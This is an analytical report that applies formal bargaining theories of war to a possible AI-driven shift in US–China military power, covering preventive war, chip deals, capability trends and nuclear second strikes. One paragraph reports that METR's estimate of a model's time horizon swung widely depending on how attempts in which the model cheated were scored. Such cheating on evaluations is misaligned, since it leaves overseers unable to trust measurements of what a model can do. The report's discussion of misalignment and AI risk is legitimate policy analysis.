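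We should expect more of this disagreement when a weapon is new. Armies that have used artillery against each other for a century can argue from a shared record, but with an untried weapon they have to rely on theory.

### The bomber before and after 1938

Strategic bombing is an example, because before the Second World War no country had tried to defeat another great power mainly from the air. British planners in 1937 thought that a German air offensive might last sixty days and kill 600,000 people. German airmen expected much less from their own bombers. In September 1938 General Hellmuth Felmy, who was responsible for planning an air war against Britain, reported that the Luftwaffe could not win one with the forces it had.

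That same month, Britain pressed Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland, partly out of fear of the bombers. The two forecasts were far apart, but the error made a settlement easier because the British thought Germany was stronger in the air than the Germans did. Slantchev's model gives the same result. If B rates A's forces more highly than A does, B will offer more than the minimum A would accept, and A will take the offer.

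By the summer of 1940 the two countries were at war, and the mistake was now the opposite one. Luftwaffe leaders expected to defeat the British fighter force over southern England in about four days, and to destroy the rest of the air force and its factories in about four weeks. The British chiefs of staff thought that the navy and air force together could prevent an invasion as long as the air force survived. To protect it, they relied on a system of radar stations and control rooms that had never faced an attack on this scale. Hitler appealed for peace in July, and Britain refused.

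The Luftwaffe failed, and in September Hitler postponed the invasion indefinitely. Blainey called this sort of correction "the stinging ice of reality". Battles show each side how strong the other is, and once their estimates are close enough, a settlement becomes possible again, though Britain and Germany never reached one. Some of the German error in 1940 came from private information, because the Germans did not know how the British used radar. Secrecy explains less about 1938, when the Germans knew more about their own bombers than the British did and expected less of them than the British did.

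### Systems that no peer has faced

No great power has yet used an AI system to plan or direct a campaign against another. Armies have tested such systems in exercises and simulations, and some have used AI against weaker or less advanced opponents. This experience does not establish how well the systems would work against a rival that had its own AI and would jam their communications, feed them false data and change tactics once the fighting began.

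Suppose A has an AI system that plans air attacks and coordinates thousands of drones. A has an 80% chance of beating B if the system works as well in war as it does in exercises, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Both governments have seen the same exercises. A's generals are 90% sure that the system will work. B's generals, who have spent years on jamming and deception, think the chance is 40%.

A therefore puts its own chance of victory at 0.75, while B thinks the two sides are evenly matched. Their estimates of their own chances add up to 1.25, and if war costs each side 0.1, no settlement satisfies both. Slantchev writes the same condition in a form that separates the two sources of trouble:

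(gap in confidence) × (difference the system would make) > cA + cB.

Here the gap in confidence is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the system would make a difference of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the left side is 0.25, which exceeds the 0.2 on the right. Disagreement about AI is dangerous when at least one side believes that AI could decide the war. If the system could only raise A's chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the left side could never be more than 0.1, and the two governments could disagree completely about whether it worked and still have a deal available.

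A's threat to fight would not change B's mind in this example, because it would only confirm that A trusts its system, which B already knew. A could run another exercise, but B doubts that the system would work against an intelligent enemy trying to defeat it, and an exercise that A designs cannot test that.

AI capabilities are hard to measure even without an adversary. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the results robust.

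A time horizon measures task length, so a general could not turn 11.3 or 270 hours into a probability of winning a war, which also depends on ships, ammunition and whether officers follow the model's advice. But the three figures show how people can agree about what a model did and disagree about how capable it is. An officer deciding whether to rely on the model might count cheating as failure, while one worried about what it could do to an opponent might count the same behaviour as evidence of ability.

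Such uncertainty could also lead each government to assume the worst about the other's AI, as the British did about German bombers in 1938, and concede more than it had to. Mutual optimism requires each side to judge its own untested systems more favourably than its rival does. Overconfidence would make that more likely, but so would an honest disagreement about doctrine, since armies tend to buy weapons that suit their own theories of war.

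High enough costs can also preserve a settlement. Two probabilities cannot add up to more than 2, so if cA + cB is at least 1, no amount of optimism can satisfy the condition. If Washington and Beijing both thought that a war over Taiwan would probably turn nuclear, each might put its costs at more than half the value of the stake, and confidence in AI could not then rule out a deal. The condition is much easier to meet if both expect a short, limited war. It is easier still if a government believes that its AI would shield it from most of the damage, because that belief raises its estimated chance of victory and lowers its estimated costs.

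## How a coming shift in power can cause war now

Secrets and misjudgements can lead to war, but removing them does not always prevent it. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By August 1939 it had a much clearer idea. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell accepts that some uncertainty remained but argues that Britain fought because it had learned what Germany wanted and was unwilling to grant it.

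Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information alone. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon, who compiled these figures, observed that after a few years of fighting the two sides usually understand each other's strength, tactics and resolve quite well. If private information were the only obstacle to a settlement, they should have been able to reach one by then.

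To look for causes of war other than secrets, Powell assumes that both sides know everything relevant about each other. War can still happen if both governments know that power is about to shift.

### Why the rising state cannot pay enough

Slantchev gives a two-period version of the argument. Suppose a declining state, A, and a rising state, B, are dividing a province whose use is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A's chance of winning a war is pH this year and will fall to pL next year. Whoever wins a war this year keeps the province for both years, and each side bears its cost of war once. A makes the offers, and B either accepts or fights.

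A first has to work out what will happen next year. Power will not shift again after that, so the two states will settle, and A will demand the top of the bargaining range, pL + cB. This year A can get at most the whole province, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth no more than 1 + pL + cB to A, while a war this year is worth 2pH − cA. A prefers war when

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1.

Suppose pH is 0.8 and war costs each side 0.1. If A's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, the left side is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, so A attacks. If it will fall only to 0.5, the left side is 0.9, so A does not attack.

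When A's chance is about to fall to 0.3, B would rather give up the whole province this year than fight. B would get nothing now and 0.6 next year, twice the 0.3 it can expect from a war. A would get 1 this year and 0.4 next year, for a total of 1.4. But A can expect 1.5 from fighting, and B has nothing more to offer this year.

B would like to make up the difference later. If it could guarantee A 0.6 of the province next year, A would get 1.6 in total and B would get 0.4, so both would be better off than if they fought. But next year B will be able to get 0.6 by fighting, so it will not settle for 0.4. A knows this, so it attacks while its chance of winning is still 0.8.

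This assumes that the province is all B has to offer. If B could also pay A money this year or give way in another dispute, it might prevent war even before a large shift in power. The danger is greatest when the rising state has little to offer now but is expected to become much stronger.

A also has a strong position in these negotiations, because the state that makes the final offer can claim everything saved by avoiding war. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) has the rising state, B, make the offers instead. B then leaves A with only pL − cA next year, which is no better for A than fighting then. If the two years matter equally, A attacks whenever 2pH − pL is greater than 1, which means whenever B's chance of winning will more than double. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 is now enough for war, although A would have tolerated it if A had been making the offers. So a state has more reason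 to attack if it expects to lose its influence over the terms of a settlement along with its military advantage.

### Fear of a bad peace

In Slantchev's version, A knows that B will never attack. A fears only the terms of the later peace, as in Fearon's account of preventive war. *Preventive War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, describes the declining state as choosing between a costly war on good terms now and peace on bad terms later.

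The United States or China could believe that the other would never attack and still worry about what it would demand over Taiwan or trade if AI made it much stronger. Many people respond to fears of an AI-driven war by arguing that the rising state has no wish to attack anyone. They may say that China mainly wants AI for its economy, or that the United States would never start a war with another nuclear power. Even if they are right, the rising state would have to limit what it could later demand to reassure its rival, and a promise not to invade would not do that.

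It is also unclear which state is declining. If American laboratories pull further ahead and their lead turns into military power, China is the declining state, even if its own armed forces improve every year. If China is catching up, the United States is the declining state. A state that is getting stronger can still have a motive for preventive war if its rival is getting stronger faster.

In real cases, the fear of a bad peace is hard to separate from the fear of a later attack. *Putin's Preventive War* includes both fears in the logic of preventive war, and finds Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine consistent with that logic. It also gives the example of Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, before Egypt could absorb a large new supply of weapons. A leader who expected either invasion or coercion would have wanted to strike before those weapons were ready.

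The cost of staying armed, which Slantchev thought helped bring China into the Korean War, may tempt a government to attack even when it is confident it can deter its rival. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles about the forces the United States would need once the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal. Eisenhower thought these forces would deter the Soviets, but feared that paying for them indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment. The United States kept paying for the forces and did not attack.

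### How large the shift has to be

Powell wanted a condition that would apply beyond two periods. In work published in 2004, he had found that the same mechanism explained coups, long civil wars and preventive wars in models that other researchers had built for different purposes. In each case, two sides were dividing a stream of benefits. Either could use force to secure a share, but force destroyed some of the benefits, and neither could commit to a future division.

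Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. To both, a benefit next period is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now (for example, δ = 0.9), so the whole stream is worth V = 1/(1 − δ). Let WA and WB be what A and B could expect from a war now, and let WB′ be what B could expect from a war next period, when it is stronger.

B can give A at most the entire benefit of this period, which is worth 1. From next period on, B will insist on at least WB′, which leaves no more than V − WB′ for A. A values that at δ(V − WB′) today. A therefore fights if WA is greater than 1 + δ(V − WB′). Since 1 + δV is equal to V, we can rearrange this as

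δWB′ − WB > V − (WA + WB).

Powell's condition for war is that the growth in B's power in one period (the left side) is larger than the surplus that peace saves (the right side). That surplus is the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two states would have left after a war.

Slantchev's example meets the condition if we count two years and value them equally. B can expect 0.3 from a war this year and 0.6 from one next year, so the shift is 0.3. The province is worth 2 over the two years and a war would leave 1.8, so the surplus is 0.2. The shift is larger than the surplus, so A attacks. If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, B can expect 0.4 from a war next year. The shift is then 0.1, which is smaller than the surplus, and A has no reason to fight.

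The condition is simpler if power shifts only once. Suppose B's chance of winning rises by Δ and then stays the same, and a war destroys a fraction d of what the states are dividing. If both states are very patient, A attacks when Δ > d/(1 − d).

| Share of the stake that war destroys | Rise in B's chance of winning above which A attacks |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 percentage points |
| 10% | about 11 percentage points |
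| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 33% | about 50 percentage points |
| 50% or more | no rise is large enough |

The last row is somewhat reassuring if both governments expect a war to go nuclear. A state that would lose half of everything by fighting is better off accepting any peace its rival might later impose, provided it cares only about the stake in the model. The first row is less reassuring, because if a government thinks it can destroy a few data centres and suffer little in return, a small expected shift in power could be reason enough to attack.

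Patience makes war more likely here, although it usually helps people cooperate, because someone who cheats now loses the benefits of working together later. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3 and a war would destroy 10% of the stake. A attacks only if it values the next period at more than about 44% of the present one. A government that thinks only about the present would accept what B offers today and leave its successors to bargain from a weaker position.

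### Can a slow shift cause war?

Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period, which suggests that B could avoid war by growing slowly. If war destroys 10% of the stake, A attacks when B's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 11 percentage points. An immediate fall in A's chance from 0.8 to 0.3 is a shift of 50 points, so A attacks. If the same fall happens in five equal steps, each shift is 10 points, which is too small to make A attack.

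Krainin (2015) studied shifts that continue over many periods and found, by contrast, that a relatively slow shift can also cause a preventive war if it is persistent enough. This result connects bargaining theory with the older power transition theory, which is about great powers overtaking each other over long periods.

The five-step example illustrates how this might happen. Let each period be a year, and suppose that A values next year at 95% of this year. If A fights now, it has an 80% chance of winning the 90% of the stake that survives, so war is worth 72% of the total to A. Suppose instead that B lets A have everything for the next five years. After that, B will be strong enough to insist on 63%, which leaves A at most 37%. The first five years make up about 23% of the total value, so peace is worth at most 51% to A. A therefore prefers to fight now, even though no single step would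 have been enough to provoke a war.

Even if A's fall is spread over fifteen years and A can foresee it from the start, A is still better off fighting, because peace would be worth at most about 71% to it. If the fall takes twenty years, peace could be worth as much as 77%, and B can concede enough to keep A from fighting. A slower shift is safer because B has more time to make concessions while it is still weak.

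Another weakness of comparing only one period with the next is that the answer depends on how long a period is. Power rarely shifts much in a week, so a government that could reconsider every week would almost never see a large shift between decisions. By a strict one-period test, it would hardly ever attack, even if it was going to lose most of its power within a year. The length of a period matters much less if we compare A's position today with its position at the end of the shift.

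A preventive war can happen without a rapid shift in power, although a rapid shift makes one more likely. An AI takeoff that within a year doubled a state's chance of winning a war would leave it almost no time to compensate its declining rival. A gradual shift over a decade could still lead to war if the declining state was patient and expected fighting to do it little damage.

Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. Suppose both governments expect the balance of power to stay the same for eight years and then move sharply towards B. A has no reason to attack in the first year, because it will be just as strong in the seventh. The two states can bargain peacefully until shortly before the shift, when war becomes a danger. If an AI race followed this pattern, we could learn little from years of peaceful competition about what would happen once a takeoff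 seemed close.

### Bargaining over power itself

So far we have assumed that B can't do anything about its own rise. Chadefaux thinks this is implausible. If B knows that its growing strength will lead A to attack, it could give up some of that strength, for instance by abandoning a weapons programme or moving its troops away from the border.

In Chadefaux's model, each period's offer divides both a territory, which the states value for its own sake, and a stock of military resources. A state's share of these resources determines its chance of winning the next war. Chadefaux proves that under these rules the two states never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

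In our example, A attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.3. If B gives up enough weapons for that chance to fall only to 0.5, A no longer wants to attack. B will get 0.4 next year instead of 0.6, but it could expect only 0.3 from a war now. Giving up weapons is more convincing than promising to be generous, because it reduces what B will be able to demand.

A shift in power therefore cannot fully explain a war. Something must also have prevented the states from bargaining over the shift, or made bargaining not worth doing. Chadefaux identifies three possible obstacles: third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility (how well one resource can substitute for another).

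States do sometimes bargain over power. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban crisis of 1962 by negotiating over missiles that would have strengthened the Soviet position once operational, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002. But giving up an advantage does not guarantee peace. Chadefaux also cites the French prime minister's order on 30 July 1914 to keep troops ten kilometres from the German frontier, and Germany declared war on France four days later. A state can sometimes take back an advantage it has given up, as Germany did when it sent its army into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936.

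Conceding strategic territory such as the Golan Heights makes A stronger, so B finds the next demand harder to refuse. According to Powell, Fearon showed in 1996 that B still need not fight over the first small concession. If each small gain makes A only slightly stronger, A can take the territory a slice at a time, always asking for little enough that B prefers to give way. B may end up losing a great deal without the two states ever fighting.

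The result fails if one of the slices contains something like a mountain pass that would suddenly make A much stronger, because B may fight to keep it. Fearon assumed that war has a fixed cost, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits, so in his version even a tiny jump in power can cause war between very patient states. Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fraction d of those benefits. The jump must then be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war, the same threshold as for a sudden shift in power. If war destroys 20% of the stake, the threshold is 25 points, so a pass that raises A's chance of winning by 10 points is not enough to cause war.

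Chadefaux adds that Fearon's peaceful outcome depends on both states being equally patient, and that bargaining can fail if one of them cares more about the future or if a third state is involved.

### Would trading chips help?

Computing power might seem well suited to this kind of bargain. Washington could let China buy more advanced chips so that the American lead grew more slowly, or both governments could limit the size of their data centres. They could adjust chip sales and data centre limits in small steps. If military power rose smoothly with computing power, Fearon's result would suggest that they could keep bargaining without a war.

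However, a small concession in AI may also shift power sharply, as giving up a mountain pass can. If a certain amount of computing power allowed AI systems to take over most AI research, the last shipment of chips needed to reach that amount would be worth far more than the first. Neither government would know exactly where the threshold was. A cautious seller might then refuse harmless shipments, and a buyer might suspect the seller of stopping just short of the threshold.

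Chips also differ from the military resources in Chadefaux's basic model, which have no use except in war. A state that gives up chips loses medical research and business software as well as weapons. It will want compensation for these losses, so the other side must offer more to get a deal, but a deal is still possible.

A more serious problem is that chips soon become outdated. Suppose the United States is the rising state and sells China enough chips this year to keep the balance steady. In a few years China will need newer ones, and the United States will have to sell those too. That requires another promise, which the United States may have reason to break once it is ahead. Selling chips therefore reassures China less than destroying a weapon that takes ten years to build. A sale would do more good if China could use the chips to develop something lasting, such as its own chip industry,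 but Washington would be most reluctant to make that kind of sale.

Limits on data centres have a similar weakness, since a state can keep to its limit and still become stronger by improving its algorithms. This is one way Chadefaux's fungibility problem could arise. Another country could also undermine the limits by building the data centres that the first two had agreed not to build.

Bargaining over AI could still work if the governments renewed their agreement every year, the balance of power shifted only slightly in any one year, and each government could detect a breach before it changed the balance much. But they would have to trust each other at the next renewal, so yearly agreements would reduce the commitment problem without solving it.

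### Testing the theory in a laboratory

It is hard to tell from history whether people respond to commitment problems in this way, because researchers would need to know what leaders expected to happen to the balance of power and how much they cared about the future. Even a single leader's view of preventive war can change. Otto von Bismarck once said that no government would be foolish enough to let its enemy choose the moment for an inevitable war, but as he grew more cautious, he compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

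In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley controlled people's expectations by having them play a bargaining game for money. He paired players anonymously and had one propose how to divide a resource worth 1, which the other could accept or reject. If they agreed, they might go on to divide a new resource of the same size in the next round. If the second player refused, each paid 0.2 and a computer drew a winner, who received the whole resource in that round and any later ones.

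The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the draw in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. The other player was in decline and had to decide whether to reject the first offer while the odds were still good. The chance of another round was 30% in one version of the game and 70% in the other, and the 70% version gave the declining player much more reason to worry about the future. Each version had 36 players in three groups of 12. Players went through everyone else in their group twice, and Tingley focused on the second pass, when they had more experience.

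In theory, the declining player should reject every first offer in the long version, whereas in the short version the proposer should offer 0.73 and the other player should accept. The actual results were much less tidy:

| | Short future (30% chance of another round) | Long future (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| First offers the theory expects players to reject | None | All |
| First offers that players rejected | 51% | 63% |
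| Rejections of first offers of at least half | 45% | 61% |

The overall 12-percentage-point difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is not conclusive. If the length of the future made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance of a gap that large in the predicted direction. The difference was clearer for offers of at least half the resource, and clearer still for offers of 0.7 or more. This makes sense, because players in both versions rejected most very low offers, which left little room for the length of the future to affect their decisions.

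The 51% rejection rate in the short version is harder to explain, since the theory predicts no rejections there. Some of these players had good reason to refuse, because proposers offered too little. The average first offer was 0.56 the first time through and 0.63 the second, compared with a predicted 0.73. Offers moved closer to the prediction as players gained experience, but many bargains still failed for reasons unrelated to a long future. Even in the long version, players accepted more than a third of the offers they should have rejected.

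Tingley's experiment shows that a given shift in power leads to more fighting when people expect to live with its consequences for longer. The proposer's odds improved from 30% to 70% in both versions, so the experiment does not show how often people would have fought if power had stayed the same, or whether a larger shift would have led to more fighting. Tingley notes that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas independently found a similar effect of a longer future in a 2009 working paper, using a different model.

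The players were also students deciding over a few dollars. They had no advisers, and no elections or lives were at stake. Tingley left any mention of war out of the instructions so that the players would respond only to the incentives. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the reasoning, but the result is little evidence of whether a cabinet would reason the same way.

### Looking for the pattern in history

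Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examines twelve shifts in power between great powers from 1860 to 1945, some of which led to war. He argues that whether a shift leads to war depends mainly on the declining state's military strategy. The declining state is likely to attack if it plans to win by manoeuvre, using rapid movements to throw the enemy into confusion, but is likely to let the shift pass if it expects to win by attrition, gradually wearing the enemy down.

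This is compatible with Powell's condition. A state that expects to win quickly probably also expects the war to destroy little, so the surplus that peace saves looks small and a moderate shift in power may exceed it. But twelve cases are too few to separate the effect of strategy from the effects of other differences between them. A government might also choose a manoeuvre strategy because it had already decided on war, in which case the strategy would be a result of the decision, not its cause.

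A larger set of cases would not solve every problem, because the most dangerous shifts may never happen. Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, not economic growth. If a rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, a sensible government will not make it. The records would then show no shift and no war, even though the threat of preventive war had stopped the investment. The large shifts that do appear may mostly be ones that rivals failed to notice, could not stop or were prepared to accept. Finding only a weak link between past shifts and past wars would therefore tell researchers little about how a government would react to a shift that it could see coming and still had time to prevent.

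## How far and how fast AI could shift military power

A coming shift in power causes war only if it is large compared with what the fighting would destroy. The rapid improvement in AI systems, often cited by people who expect such a shift, is two steps removed from p, the probability of winning in the bargaining model. *AI capability* is what a system can do on a test or at a task. *Usable military power* is what a state's armed forces can do with that system after buying equipment, training crews and rewriting their plans. The *probability of winning* also depends on the rival's forces, geography and what the war is about.

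Models of conflict often set a state's chance of winning equal to its share of the two sides' combined military power. Two equally strong states, A and B, then each have a 50% chance. If B increases its power by 50%, its chance rises only to 60%, and if it doubles its power, to 67%. If a war would destroy 10% of the stake, a patient A would fight only if it expected B's chance to rise by more than about 11 percentage points, which would require B's usable power to grow by about 57%. If the war would destroy 20%, B's power would have to triple.

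### How fast AI is improving

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR has since cut some recent estimates by up to 20%, and later estimates from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The series therefore doesn't show whether progress sped up again during 2026.

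The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by roughly 15 points a year, with no clear sign of further acceleration.

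A fast takeoff would probably require AI to speed up AI research, and AI is doing more of that research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though these figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

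There is less evidence that this work produces better research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Claude's share of the research was tiny until 2026, so any effect may not have appeared in Epoch's index yet. For now, the figures show rapid growth, but they don't show that the growth sustains itself.

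### What a lead is worth

If the United States and China improve their AI equally fast, the balance between them need not change. A shift in power requires one of them to be ahead. How far ahead depends on the length of the lead and the pace of progress, because a state that is a year behind falls further short when capability doubles more often:

| Length of lead | Ratio if capability doubles every six months | Ratio if it doubles every four months |
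|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 4 | 8 |
| 2 years | 16 | 64 |

If capability is measured by METR's time horizon, a one-year lead at the faster pace would let the leader's AI systems complete tasks eight times as long as those its rival's systems can complete, but the strength of its air force would not grow by the same factor.

Forecasts of the American lead in AI vary with the policy they assume. In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. If the United States and its allies tighten export controls, stop chip smuggling and adopt AI quickly, they could keep a lead of one to two years over Chinese companies. If they don't, China could stay close behind by renting computers abroad and training cheap models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with these Chinese companies,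 so it has a commercial interest in the first policy.

Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had about 15%. GPU clusters are the groups of linked chips that companies use to train and run AI. Segal expects the gap between the AI powers and everyone else to widen if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves. Patell and Guest say the American lead over all other countries, including China, could widen in the same way. If the leader's capability doubled every three months and the follower's every six, the ratio between them would quadruple each year. But the leader would have to keep its methods and models from the follower, and American companies have not been good at that so far.

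### From capability to military power

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, examines the next step in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Its starting point is that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes this would prove unworkable. CNAS proposes five channels through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, and each would affect p differently:

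- Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity could change p a great deal, but only after the state had turned its new wealth into ships, missiles and trained people.
- Influence over the global information environment would mostly affect p indirectly, for example by making allies less willing to help.
- New military capabilities could change p quickly if they were software, and more slowly if they needed factories.
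- Large-scale misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, could weaken the state that built them. Reaching AGI first might then lower p.
- Political effects, such as unrest over lost jobs, could weaken either state.

CNAS also divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. In the bargaining model, the prospect of a rival having AGI alone gives a state a motive for preventive war. The motive is weaker if the state expects to catch up soon, because p may then move back. CNAS points out that the phases may blur together because AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment.

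Fearon made a similar argument about delays in his chapter of the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues. Even if an AGI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight brilliantly, someone would still have to design the factories and production lines, and the armed forces would then face thousands more decisions about how to use the drones. People and departments would disagree about these decisions and hide information from each other. Fearon suspects that the most important military effect of AGI may be on the defence industry, and that the winner will be the state whose government and society can reorganise production best. That could change p a lot, but it would take years.

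Cyberattacks could work faster. Fearon accepts that an AGI would greatly strengthen its side's conventional forces, at least for a while, if it could find every hostile intrusion in that side's networks while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Early adopters have gained from new technology in this way before, as when drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

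### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

Some writers expect the change in p to be enormous and immediate. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing for Lawfare in 2025, imagine a state with AGI sending the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings against its enemies' cyber defences. They can easily imagine the first country with AGI being able to win a war at once, perhaps against all other countries combined. Patell and Guest also mention new "wonder weapons" and expertly designed influence operations, though they call all of these possibilities speculative.

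*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds this expectation into a formal model. In the model, the first state to develop an AGI that does what the state wants dominates its rival completely, and the rival cannot retaliate. In this report's terms, the leader's p jumps to almost 1. But the model assumes this jump without explaining how AGI would cause it. An ordinary military advantage, however large, would not produce it if the rival could still destroy the leader's cities.

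The leader would therefore have to overcome its rival's secure second strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and their command posts very quickly, and that AI-based intelligence could locate missiles and submarines. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. A state could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, cut the links between the rival's leaders and its forces, or shoot down whatever the rival fired.

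### Why a second strike is hard to defeat

Fearon, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary less because of their enormous power than because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had another great power as an ally. Now its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AGI would not make a nuclear-armed state safe to invade.

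To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all would work would be only 37%. If each worked 99.99% of the time, the chance would be about 90%, but without a realistic test the attacker would have no good way to know which figure was right.

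Submarines are the hardest targets. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which may be able to detect the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. But Winter-Levy points out that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and that nuclear submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with each other. Each may carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Andrew Lim has suggested to Fearon that if AI did make submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

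AI might do better against missiles on trucks. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and software that recognises launchers could greatly shrink the area to search and bomb. But the defender doesn't need advanced AI to cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive the trucks faster or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book that Fearon relies on, Edward Geist argues that combining data from so many sensors while the defender tries to deceive them may be computationally intractable even for an extremely capable machine.

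A cyberattack on a rival's command system might give the attacker some time, but would leave the weapons intact. States can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and keep backups. The attacker could not test its software on the real system without appearing to start a war. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order them to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

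The attacker also has the advantage in missile defence. The defender has under 30 minutes to find the warheads among cheaper decoys and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that would pass beneath such a system. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, and compares this to the drones that Ukraine smuggled deep into Russia to attack airfields.

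Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore a second strike would bring their own dangers. Horowitz (2026) expects that nuclear states that are less confident in their second strike will be more likely to use AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed. So AI could make war more likely even if these countermeasures kept p from changing much.

### How good would a first strike have to be?

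Even destroying 95% of a rival's nuclear weapons might not end deterrence. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, the remaining 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. A rival with 600 warheads would have 30 left.

Suppose instead that the attack either destroys everything or fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a condition for when the gamble is worthwhile. Let V be the value of disarming the rival, π the probability of success, D the damage from a failed attack and I the cost of making the attempt. A first strike pays only if

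V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we ignore I and assume that retaliation would do the attacker 20 times as much harm as victory is worth, the attacker needs at least a 95% chance of complete success. If the harm is 100 times as great, the attacker needs 99%. An AI system that raised the chance from 10% to 80% would be an extraordinary achievement, but the attack would still bring the attacker far more expected harm than benefit.

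In a forthcoming paper that Patell and Guest cite, Coates also concludes that having powerful AI alone is unlikely to give a state a decisive strategic advantage, because several demanding technical conditions would have to hold. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the United States did not try to conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence because the early American arsenal was small and the Soviet army was very large.

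### An auction in risk

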